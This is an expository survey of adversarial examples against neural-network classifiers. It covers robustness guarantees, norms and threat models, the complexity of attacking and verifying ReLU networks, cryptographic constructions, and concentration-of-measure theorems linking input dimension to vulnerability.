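# Why one adversarial example defeats a robustness guarantee, and how input dimension matters

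## What a robustness guarantee claims and what refutes it

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, which are trained by fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to labelled examples. A network can label nearly every photograph in a test correctly and still mislabel one of them after someone alters it by an amount too small to see. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A robustness guarantee is a promise that the model will give the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input.

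A robustness guarantee covers every input in a region, so one adversarial example in that region refutes it. Many researchers have studied whether this imbalance between defending and attacking gets worse as the input dimension grows.

### Inputs as points, changes as distances

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so a computer stores it as 3,072 numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. The number of coordinates is the input dimension. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the first.

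Calling a perturbation small requires a norm, which is a measure of its size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that most work uses either the l2 or the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can rank perturbations in opposite order. Raising every coordinate of the image by 8 levels has an l-infinity size of 8 and an l2 size of about 443 (8 times the square root of 3,072). Changing one coordinate by 200 levels has a size of 200 in both norms, so it is the larger perturbation in l-infinity but the smaller in l2.

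For a fixed norm and radius ε, the perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. The ball is round in the l2 norm and a cube in the l-infinity norm.

The ball is one part of a threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker may change and know. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy dated 2017) gives an early and careful threat model for attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. It specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability separately. The goal was to get a single malicious sample past the detector. The paper considered an attacker who has the trained model and one who knows only its type and input format and must train a substitute on similar data. Capability was limited by a maximum distance from the original file, with extra rules where the domain required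 them, since an attacker cannot feasibly delete content from a PDF. The attack easily evaded the detectors by using gradient descent to lower the detector's score, returning to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step went outside it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that made the network output that label. Exact minimisation was too hard, so they approximated it, and still found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.54%, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, reduced its accuracy on its training images to zero.

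### "For every" against "there is"

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the standard formal definition. A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if:

*for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).*

The negation of that sentence is:

*there is an x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).*

The defender has to show that the model's answer stays the same at every point in the ball around x, while the attacker only has to produce one point where it changes. Anyone can check that point by measuring its distance from x and running the model once, regardless of how the attacker found it or how many attempts failed first. A defender who has tried a million points in the ball without seeing the answer change has checked only those points, and the answer could still change at another.

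A million points is very little. Suppose the threat model allows each of the 3,072 numbers to move by up to 8 levels in either direction. Each coordinate then has 17 possible values, counting no change at all. Two coordinates give 17 × 17 = 289 inputs, which a computer can check at once. All 3,072 give 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A machine that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 10³⁷⁶⁰ years. (The count ignores clipping: a pixel value already at 0 cannot go lower. If every value sat at the end of its range, 9 choices would remain for each, and the ball would still hold about 10²⁹³¹ inputs.)

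The ball contains too many inputs to check one by one, but that does not show that it contains a failure, or that a defender has no other way to rule one out. A linear classifier, for example, computes a weighted total of the coordinates and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is above or below zero. Changing each coordinate by up to 8 levels can move the total by at most 8 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the total is further from zero than that, one short calculation is enough to show that all 10³⁷⁸⁰ inputs get the same label. Neural networks have no such simple formula, and complexity theory gives reasons to expect that no fast exact method exists for them in general.

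### What one failure costs the defender

How much damage a single adversarial example does depends on what the defender claimed.

If a guarantee claims robustness at one particular input, a single adversarial example within the stated radius makes it false. The claim may still hold at a smaller radius.

Published results mostly concern robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly throughout their perturbation balls. On a test set of N inputs, one failure at an input previously counted as robust lowers this figure by 1/N, or 0.01 percentage points when N is 10,000. To discredit a reported robust accuracy of 60%, an attacker must succeed on many inputs, though only once on each. Each input should therefore be scored against all the attacks together, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends, so that it fails if any attack breaks it. Suppose a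 model classifies 100 images correctly, one attack breaks 30 of them and a second breaks a different 30. Robust accuracy on these images would appear to be 70% under either attack alone, but it is at most 40% because the attacks together break 60.

The strongest claim is robustness at every possible input, and one failure anywhere refutes it. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has such a failure, so no attack is needed. If we turn an image labeled "cat" into one labeled "truck" by changing one coordinate at a time by one level, the label has to switch at some step, and the images before and after that step are one level apart but get different labels. Every useful classifier has such boundaries, so a sensible claim has to cover a narrower set of inputs, such as the photographs people actually take. Even then, the attacker can concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender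 has to guarantee robustness over a large part of the input space. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) counts this among the attacker's likely advantages.

### Failed attacks, certificates and an old saying

A failed attack does not show whether the ball contains no adversarial example or the attack was too weak to find one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a model "certified" by a poor attack may fall easily to a better one, but this uses the word loosely. Strictly, a certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer on a given input, so no attack that stays within the proof's assumptions can defeat it. The certificate does not cover other attacks. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 8 levels per coordinate does not protect against rotating the picture.

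Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a certificate covers, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If certified accuracy is 40% and accuracy under the best known attack is 65%, robust accuracy lies between the two. Stronger attacks may lower the 65% figure, but never below 40%. The gap may be due to weak proofs as much as weak attacks. Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it.

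Computer security faced the same problem decades earlier. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, concluded that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security", drawing on his time with a US Air Force "tiger team" that tried to break into supposedly secure machines. In every case he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. After Honeywell repaired the flaws the team had reported in Multics, the team broke in again through a flaw the repairs had introduced.

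The popular version is that the attacker has to succeed only once and the defender every time. After its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in October 1984, the Provisional IRA similarly declared that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. The University of Texas lecture *Why Security is Hard* gives the textbook version, which is that the defender must find and remove all exploitable vulnerabilities, while the attacker needs only one.

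In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson illustrated the attacker's advantage with a hypothetical product that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. Anderson calculated that a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000, and so has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. His arithmetic seems to be wrong. At those rates the defender would find about 10,000 and the chance would be 1%, which strengthens his point.

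Not all security practitioners accept the saying. *Five Lies & a Truth*, a conference talk, calls it the "Defender's Dilemma" and objects that it describes only the first moment of a break-in, when an intruder still has much to do. This objection is stronger for company networks than for a robustness guarantee, which concerns only whether a wrong label occurs inside the ball, not what happens afterwards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) complains instead that researchers accept an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and adaptations by the attacker. That part of the imbalance comes from the field's conventions, not from logic. A guarantee for one model at one radius is a legitimate claim, and an attack on some other model does not refute it.

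The defender of a classifier has one advantage over Saltzer and Schroeder's system designer, who could never be sure of having listed every threat. A perturbation ball contains, by definition, every threat the guarantee covers, so the negative requirement becomes a mathematical statement that someone can in principle prove. However, real attackers can use inputs outside the ball.

### Three meanings of "a wrong answer"

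The guarantee above compares the model's answer on x′ with its own earlier answer on x, and never mentions the truth. Other definitions do. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three, where c(x) stands for the true label of x:

| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the answer changed |
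| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the answer is wrong for the new input |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | the answer is wrong for the original input |

The three definitions agree when the model classifies x correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then equal, so all three tests compare f(x′) with the same label. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate image classifier and changes too small to see, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

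The three definitions disagree when a permitted change can alter the correct label. For example, a few grey strokes might turn a handwritten 3 into a genuine 8, and a perfect classifier would correctly change its answer. Under the error-region definition, this classifier has no adversarial examples because it is never wrong, but under the other two, its new answer counts as a failure.

The opposite case is worse for a defender, because the model looks robust but isn't. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed it for rules that answer "yes" to a string of random bits only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the model's list has 100 bits and the true list has 5. By their formulas, changing the model's answer takes about 50 bit flips on average, but making the model wrong takes at most 6. Setting the few missing bits on the true list to 1 changes the correct answer to "yes", but the model still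 answers "no" because dozens of bits on its own list are still 0.

A certificate as Brau and colleagues define it would cover this model, because it proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Robust accuracy partly fixes this by also requiring the right answer on the original input. It therefore equals the share of inputs that have no adversarial example under the corrupted-instance definition.

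All three definitions require only that a suitable x′ exist somewhere in the ball. Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it may be computationally infeasible, in which case a guarantee can be false without anyone being able to show it.

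## The computational cost of finding a failure and of excluding one

The perturbation ball around a small colour image can contain more inputs than any computer could try, but some method might determine whether the ball contains a failure without trying every input. Complexity theory studies how fast the work the best possible method needs grows with the size of the problem. For neural networks, it makes precise the imbalance between an attacker, who has to find one failure, and a defender, who has to exclude them all. It also provides a construction that reverses this imbalance.

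### Three kinds of question

Complexity theorists call a problem easy if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Running a network on one input is easy in this sense.

The class NP contains "there is" questions for which a "yes" is easy to check, such as "Is there an adversarial example in this ball?" The opposite "for every" questions, such as "Does every input in this ball get the same label?", belong to coNP, and for these a "no" is easy to check. No known form of evidence would always let a defender quickly prove that every input in the ball gets the same label.

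The class Sigma-2-P (written Σ₂ᴾ) contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some condition holds?" A chess player asks a question like this when looking for a move that is safe against every reply. Even if someone shows the player the right move, the player still has to check it against every reply.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-complete problems have no fast general method. They also believe that Sigma-2-P-complete problems would stay hard even if any NP problem could be solved in a single step.

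In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi placed three tasks in these classes for ReLU networks. These networks consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Question | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a network at x | Is there an x′ in the ball with f(x′) ≠ f(x)? | NP |
| Exclude a failure at x | Is f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball? | coNP |
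| Make a network robust at x | Are there valid parameters such that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball? | Sigma-2-P |

The first result builds on *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which proved that a more general problem is NP-complete. That problem is to decide whether some input in a given region leads a ReLU network to an output in another given region. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. For instance, the original proof used the input itself as the easily checked evidence, without showing that a suitable input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are switched on. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods find the input quickly. They also showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and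 one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

### A formula turned into a network

The hardness proofs translate logical formulas into networks. Take two statements a and b, each of which is true or false, and the formula

*(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).*

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true only if all three clauses are, which happens only when a and b are both true. Deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true is the standard NP-complete problem when each clause has three parts. (Clauses with two parts, as here, are easy, but the translation works the same way.)

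Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a translation simple enough to follow by hand. The network has one input per statement, with 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for undecided.

1. The value of "a" is twice the amount by which its input exceeds 0.5, and the value of "not a" is twice the amount by which it falls short. Both stay between 0 and 1.
2. The value of a clause is the sum of its parts, capped at 1. Two ReLUs do the capping, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) equals s up to 1 and stays at 1 after that.
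3. The network adds up the clauses and answers "yes" if the total is above 2.5, otherwise "no".

| Input (a, b) | a or b | not a or b | a or not b | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5) is the whole square of allowed inputs. The centre gets a "no" and (1, 1) gets a "yes", so (1, 1) is an adversarial example, and its coordinates are the assignment that makes the formula true.

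Suppose we add a fourth clause, (not a or not b), and raise the threshold to 3.5. No assignment satisfies all four clauses, and inputs between 0 and 1 can't reach the threshold either. Rounding any input to 0s and 1s gives an assignment that makes some clause false, and every part of that clause already had the value 0 before rounding. The total therefore never exceeds 3, so the network is robust at (0.5, 0.5).

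A fast method for deciding whether such balls contain adversarial examples would therefore also decide logical formulas quickly. Two statements can be assigned true or false in four ways, but 300 statements in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Marro and Lombardi use the same centre and radius but build the network from slightly different parts.

For robust training, some of the statements become parameters. In the three-clause example, suppose the defender fixes a before the attacker picks b. If the defender sets a to 1, the attacker sets b to 1 and gets a "yes". If the defender sets a to 0, the first clause requires b to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the label is "no" whatever the attacker does. The defender needs an a that works against every b, and deciding whether one exists is a Sigma-2-P question.

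This third result depends on restricting the network's parameters. A defender who could choose any weights would set them all to zero, and the network would give every input the same label, which is perfectly robust but useless. Training normally prevents this by requiring accuracy. Marro and Lombardi instead use a rule for which parameter values are valid, and in their proof the rule allows only 0s and 1s. The theorem makes it plausible that robust training is harder than attacking, but the training problem it covers differs somewhat from the one engineers face.

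The same pattern appears in a more natural problem, which is finding a backdoor trigger, a patch that forces a chosen label on every image, whatever the rest of the image contains. Wurm proved that this problem is Sigma-2-P-complete when the patch's values come from a finite list. It could not be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a tool that certifies robustness, unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

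### Where input dimension enters

In these translations the number of inputs grows with the formula, so they don't show whether networks with few inputs are easier to verify. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, there are at most about nᵈ regions, which a verifier can check one by one. For n = 100, that bound is 10,000 when d is 2 and 10²⁰ when d is 10. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that no method does fundamentally better, because the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to d. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that solving logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case.

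This bound ties the computation needed for an exact answer directly to input dimension, but it does not favour the attacker. It concerns the problem of deciding whether any input gives a positive output, so it applies equally to an attacker who wants to be sure of finding such an input if one exists. The attacker has an advantage because an attack does not need that certainty.

High input dimension alone does not make verification hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs is bounded. A network with 3,072 inputs but only 10 ReLUs has at most 1,024 on-off patterns, and a verifier can check each with a linear program.

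### Worst cases and real attacks

All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but the networks in the proofs are logic circuits that training on photographs would not produce.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hard cases do not depend on exactly tuned weights and persist after a slight random disturbance. The proof starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The difference between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never hides it. Soltanalian adds that this does not make typical trained networks hard to verify.

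Attacking is NP-complete too, so attackers would also struggle if practice matched the worst case. Marro and Lombardi measured how much attackers lose by using heuristic searches, which may miss the nearest adversarial example. They ran seven methods (six published attacks and random noise) on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They then compared the distance to the closest adversarial example that any method found with the exact minimum distance, computed by a solver.

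On average, the pool overestimated the l-infinity distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes, by 2.04% on CIFAR-10 and 4.65% on MNIST. If the nearest adversarial example were 8 brightness levels away, an attacker with errors of that size would find one at about 8.2 to 8.4. These average errors are for a fast version of the pool, which took about 8 hours on one desktop computer. A slower version did no better overall, with errors of 2.21% on CIFAR-10 and 4.09% on MNIST. The whole study, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 core-hours.

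The averages exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the solver could not finish, and heuristics may do worse on those. The networks were also weak, with at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Still, attackers seem to lose very little by using heuristics instead of an exact solver, at least on small networks.

Proving robustness near an input requires ruling out every adversarial example within a given radius, which can take much longer than finding one. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. It found an adversarial example near one input in 135 seconds, but took between 14 minutes and four hours to rule them out at the same radius for each of three other inputs.

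### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi also list advantages for the attacker that no theorem yet covers. An attacker can query the model and learn from its answers, while the defender often has to guess what adversarial examples will look like. The defender also cannot give up much accuracy, and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) lowered accuracy in Marro and Lombardi's networks by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Finally, the attacker can work on one input at a time.

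A defender can check robustness when an input arrives instead of trying to build it in during training. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack of radius ε on each input. If the attack finds a point within that radius that the model labels differently, the system flags the input. Otherwise, it returns the model's answer.

Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, which is at most ε away and gets a different label. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′. The exact attack on x′ then finds a change of label, and the system flags x′. So no perturbation of size up to ε can produce a wrong answer that goes unflagged.

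An attacker with a larger budget has to find an input whose whole ε-ball gets the same wrong label. This problem has the form "there is an x such that for every y", and Marro and Lombardi proved it Sigma-2-P-complete. Running the defence is only NP-hard, so the defender now has the easier problem. No design can widen this gap, because attacking a classifier is never more than one level of the polynomial hierarchy harder than running it.

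The system must perform an NP-hard computation for every input, including harmless ones. Flagged inputs also need further handling, for example by a person or a slower model, and if the underlying model is fragile everywhere, the system flags everything. An attacker who only wants to block an answer can push an input towards the boundary until the system flags it, and this does not count as a failure under the guarantee. The hardness beyond ε is again only worst-case, and Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

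Counter-Attack would need much less computation with a heuristic attack. Its flags would still be correct, but it could miss some adversarial examples, so it would lose its guarantee. The heuristic distances closely tracked the exact ones (R² averaged above 0.99), so a defender could correct for the usual overestimate and get a good estimate of robustness, though not a certificate.

### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

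Another possibility is that robust classifiers exist but training fails to find them. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" gives evidence against the hypothesis that learning a robust classifier takes too many training examples. For a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, given unlimited computing time. The paper also proves that computation can be the obstacle for learners that rely on statistical averages over the data, as most common training methods do. It constructs a task in d dimensions that a simple linear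 rule solves when there is no attacker. The two classes are well separated within a hidden subspace, but their statistics closely match those of Gaussian noise. A learner that relies on statistical averages therefore needs a number of queries exponential in d to find a robust classifier.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, the first bit of every example reveals the class, so ordinary classification is trivial. The remaining bits are truly random in one class and come from a pseudorandom generator in the other. If an attacker overwrites the first bit, the classifier has to distinguish random bits from pseudorandom ones, which is infeasible without a secret key. A robust classifier that contains the key exists, but no efficient learner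 can find it from examples.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that even the classifier with the key is efficient only against a small, fixed number of changed bits, because it tries every combination of changes. Using error-correcting codes, they built tasks where an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of all the bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is still infeasible. They also built tasks where robust classifiers exist but none are efficient.

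All of these tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that natural ones behave the same way. They proved that any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if image classification did that, so they suggest, optimistically, that efficient training methods for natural tasks exist but haven't been found yet. However, their proof counts a task as hard to learn only if a single efficient attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient learner could produce. Image classification could be hard to learn robustly in some weaker sense without yielding a one-way function.

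### Defences that rely on the attacker's limited computation

Computational hardness can also work against the attacker. Cryptographers accept a code that could be broken in principle if breaking it would take too long. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can have the same kind of protection.

One construction starts with an ordinary, vulnerable classifier and attaches a short digital signature to every input. Only the holder of a private key can create valid signatures, but anyone can verify them. Before classifying an input, the new classifier checks its signature and rejects the input if the signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the content needs a new signature, and forging one is infeasible.

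Adversarial examples still exist. Because the signature is short, the altered content with its correct signature is close to the original input, and an attacker with unlimited time could find that signature by trying every possible signature. A guarantee for every input in the ball would therefore be false, even though no realistic attacker could find a counterexample.

Sometimes a classifier cannot reject an input, for instance when a car has to react to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore also constructed a two-label task in which the classifier always answers. Attackers with realistic computing power almost never succeed on this task, while those with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time.

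Both constructions need data with cryptographic structure, which ordinary photographs lack. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a similar construction is possible for image classification. They also cite an earlier result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that rules one out when the coordinates of an input are statistically independent and perturbation size is measured by the number of coordinates changed. In that setting, an attacker can find adversarial examples in polynomial time, and the share of coordinates the attacker must change shrinks as the input dimension grows.

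## Geometric proofs that failures lie near most inputs, and whether real data fit them

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size. If the inputs that a model gets wrong form such a set, almost every input has a failure nearby, regardless of how the model works. In 2018 several groups used this idea to prove theorems about every possible classifier. The theorems assume that data spread widely through the input space, and photographs probably don't.

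### How half a sphere grows

Consider the points in n dimensions whose squared coordinates add up to 1. They form a circle when n is 2 and the surface of an ordinary ball when n is 3, and mathematicians call the set a sphere for every n. Take one half of it and add every point within a distance ε of that half, measured along the surface. With ε = 0.1, the enlarged half covers 53% of the circle and 55% of the ordinary sphere. In n dimensions it covers at least

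*1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)*

of the whole. For ε = 0.1 this gives about 0.62 at n = 100 and 0.996 at n = 1,000. At n = 3,072, the input dimension of a small colour image, the enlarged half misses at most one part in seven million. (The formula is a lower bound. The true share at n = 100 is about 0.84.)

This happens because a point's height above the equator is one of its n coordinates. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.03 when n is 1,000. Almost every point in either half therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator and can reach it with a step of that length.

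A classifier's regions are usually not half spheres, and other shapes are worse for the defender. The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, a theorem that goes back to Paul Lévy, states that a half sphere grows more slowly than any other set of the same size. Any region that covers at least half the sphere, however irregular or scattered, therefore grows at least as fast as the formula predicts.

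### The sphere theorem, step by step

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used this inequality to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some kinds of data. Suppose every input is a point on the sphere. Let V be the highest density of class c, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1, and one spread evenly over half of it has V = 2.

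Now take any classifier, and any class c to which it assigns at most half of the sphere. (At most one class can get more than half.) The theorem concerns a random input from class c. With probability at least

*1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),*

the classifier either gets this input wrong or has an adversarial example within distance ε of it. The proof has four steps.

1. The classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere, so the region where it gives other labels covers at least half.
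2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of that other region cover all but a share δ of the sphere, where δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
3. Call an input of class c safe if the classifier labels it c and also labels everything within ε of it c. A safe input must lie more than ε from the other region, so all the safe inputs fit into the leftover share δ.
4. The density of class c is never more than V times the even spread, so a random member of the class is safe with probability at most V · δ.

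For a class with V = 2 in 1,000 dimensions, at least 99% of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1, which is a tenth of the length of any input on this sphere.

The proof uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which even a perfect classifier can fail. For such a classifier, the theorem means most members of class c lie within ε of the class's true boundary. The theorem therefore does not distinguish a model's mistakes from changes to the input that would alter the correct answer.

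The theorem also depends heavily on V. If V stays fixed while n grows, the probability approaches 1. But at n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the result falls below zero once V exceeds about 236, so the formula gives no useful bound. At n = 3,072 the limit is about seven million, but densities in high dimensions can be far larger.

### The cube version, and why it says little about l-infinity

An image with n numbers, each between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube, not on a sphere. Nobody has a simple description of the sets that grow most slowly in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues started with a Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The slowest-growing sets there are half spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut. Replacing each coordinate by its percentile turns the Gaussian into a uniform distribution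 over the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Expanding a set that covers half the cube by a distance ε therefore adds at least as much probability as expanding a half space that holds half the Gaussian by 2.5ε.

The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. Let U be the highest density of the class, which is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube. For perturbations with an l2 norm of up to ε, the probability of a wrong answer or an adversarial example is at least

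*1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).*

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent where it should have π, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected this in 2026. The error is in the last step of the original proof, which uses a formula for the tail of exp(−t²) instead of the bell curve, exp(−t²/2).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected formula gives 99.3%. The formula no longer contains the input dimension n, but n still affects how much a perturbation of size 1 changes each coordinate. A perturbation of that size spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by 4.6 brightness levels out of 255. Spread over the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each by about two-thirds of a level.

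Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for attackers who may change a few coordinates by any amount. An attacker who can change k of the n coordinates succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). With U = 1, an attacker who changes 150 of 3,072 coordinates, about 5%, succeeds on at least 99.8% of inputs. In 150,528 dimensions, changing 0.7% of the coordinates is enough for the same success rate.

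The bound is the same for the l-infinity norm as for l2, but a perturbation of size 1, which is tiny in l2 when n is large, can turn any image into any other in l-infinity. At a common l-infinity limit of 8/255, or 8 pixel levels, the bound guarantees only that a set covering 50% of the cube grows to cover at least 53.1%.

A better proof would not help much, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier looks only at the first coordinate and picks a label depending on whether it is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 8 levels can change the answer only if the first coordinate is already within 8 levels of the middle, which is true of about 6% of the cube's points. Expanding either half of the cube by 8 levels raises its share of the volume from 50% to 53.1%, the smallest increase the theorem allows. In l2, a change of 0.5 is enough to change this classifier's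 answer on every input, which is a small distance compared with the cube's diagonal of 55 when n is 3,072.

The l-infinity result is somewhat stronger for small classes, but still far from "almost every input". If a class evenly fills one thousandth of the cube and the classifier assigns it exactly that much volume, the tighter form of the bound shows that at least 23% of the class's members have an adversarial example within 8 levels.

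### From a small error rate to a nearby error

A perfect classifier can fail under Shafahi and colleagues' definition. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked instead how far a typical input is from the nearest point that the model actually misclassifies. They used an artificial task in which each input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to say which. The two classes are 0.3 apart, so a classifier can be robust just by measuring an input's length.

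Their theorem concerns the inner sphere. If a model's accuracy there is p, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

*Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,*

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a single round cap centered on one pole. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that contains 1% of the points starts only about 2.33/√n above the equator. Most points are near the equator, so in high dimensions they are close to an error even under this best arrangement.

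| Error rate | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.052 |

The table gives the approximate average distance under the best possible arrangement. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million removes 99.999% of the errors but only slightly more than doubles the distance, because Φ⁻¹ rises from 2.33 to 5.20. A higher input dimension can easily cancel this gain. If n rises from 500 to 2,000, the error rate must fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to keep the distance the same.

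The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on this task came close to the bound, so their errors were about as far from typical inputs as the geometry allows. On such data, a model can become much more robust only by making fewer errors, though the theorem doesn't limit a model that makes none.

### Other spaces, and data from a generator

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument does not need a sphere. It works in any space where more than 99% of the data lie within a fixed short distance b of any set that contains at least half the data. Suppose a model errs on 1% of inputs and fewer than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The remaining inputs make up more than half, so more than 99% of all inputs lie within b of them. No error lies that close to them, so errors must make up less than 1% of inputs,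 which is a contradiction. Therefore at least half of all inputs lie within b of an error. More than 99% of inputs lie within b of that half, and so within 2b of an error.

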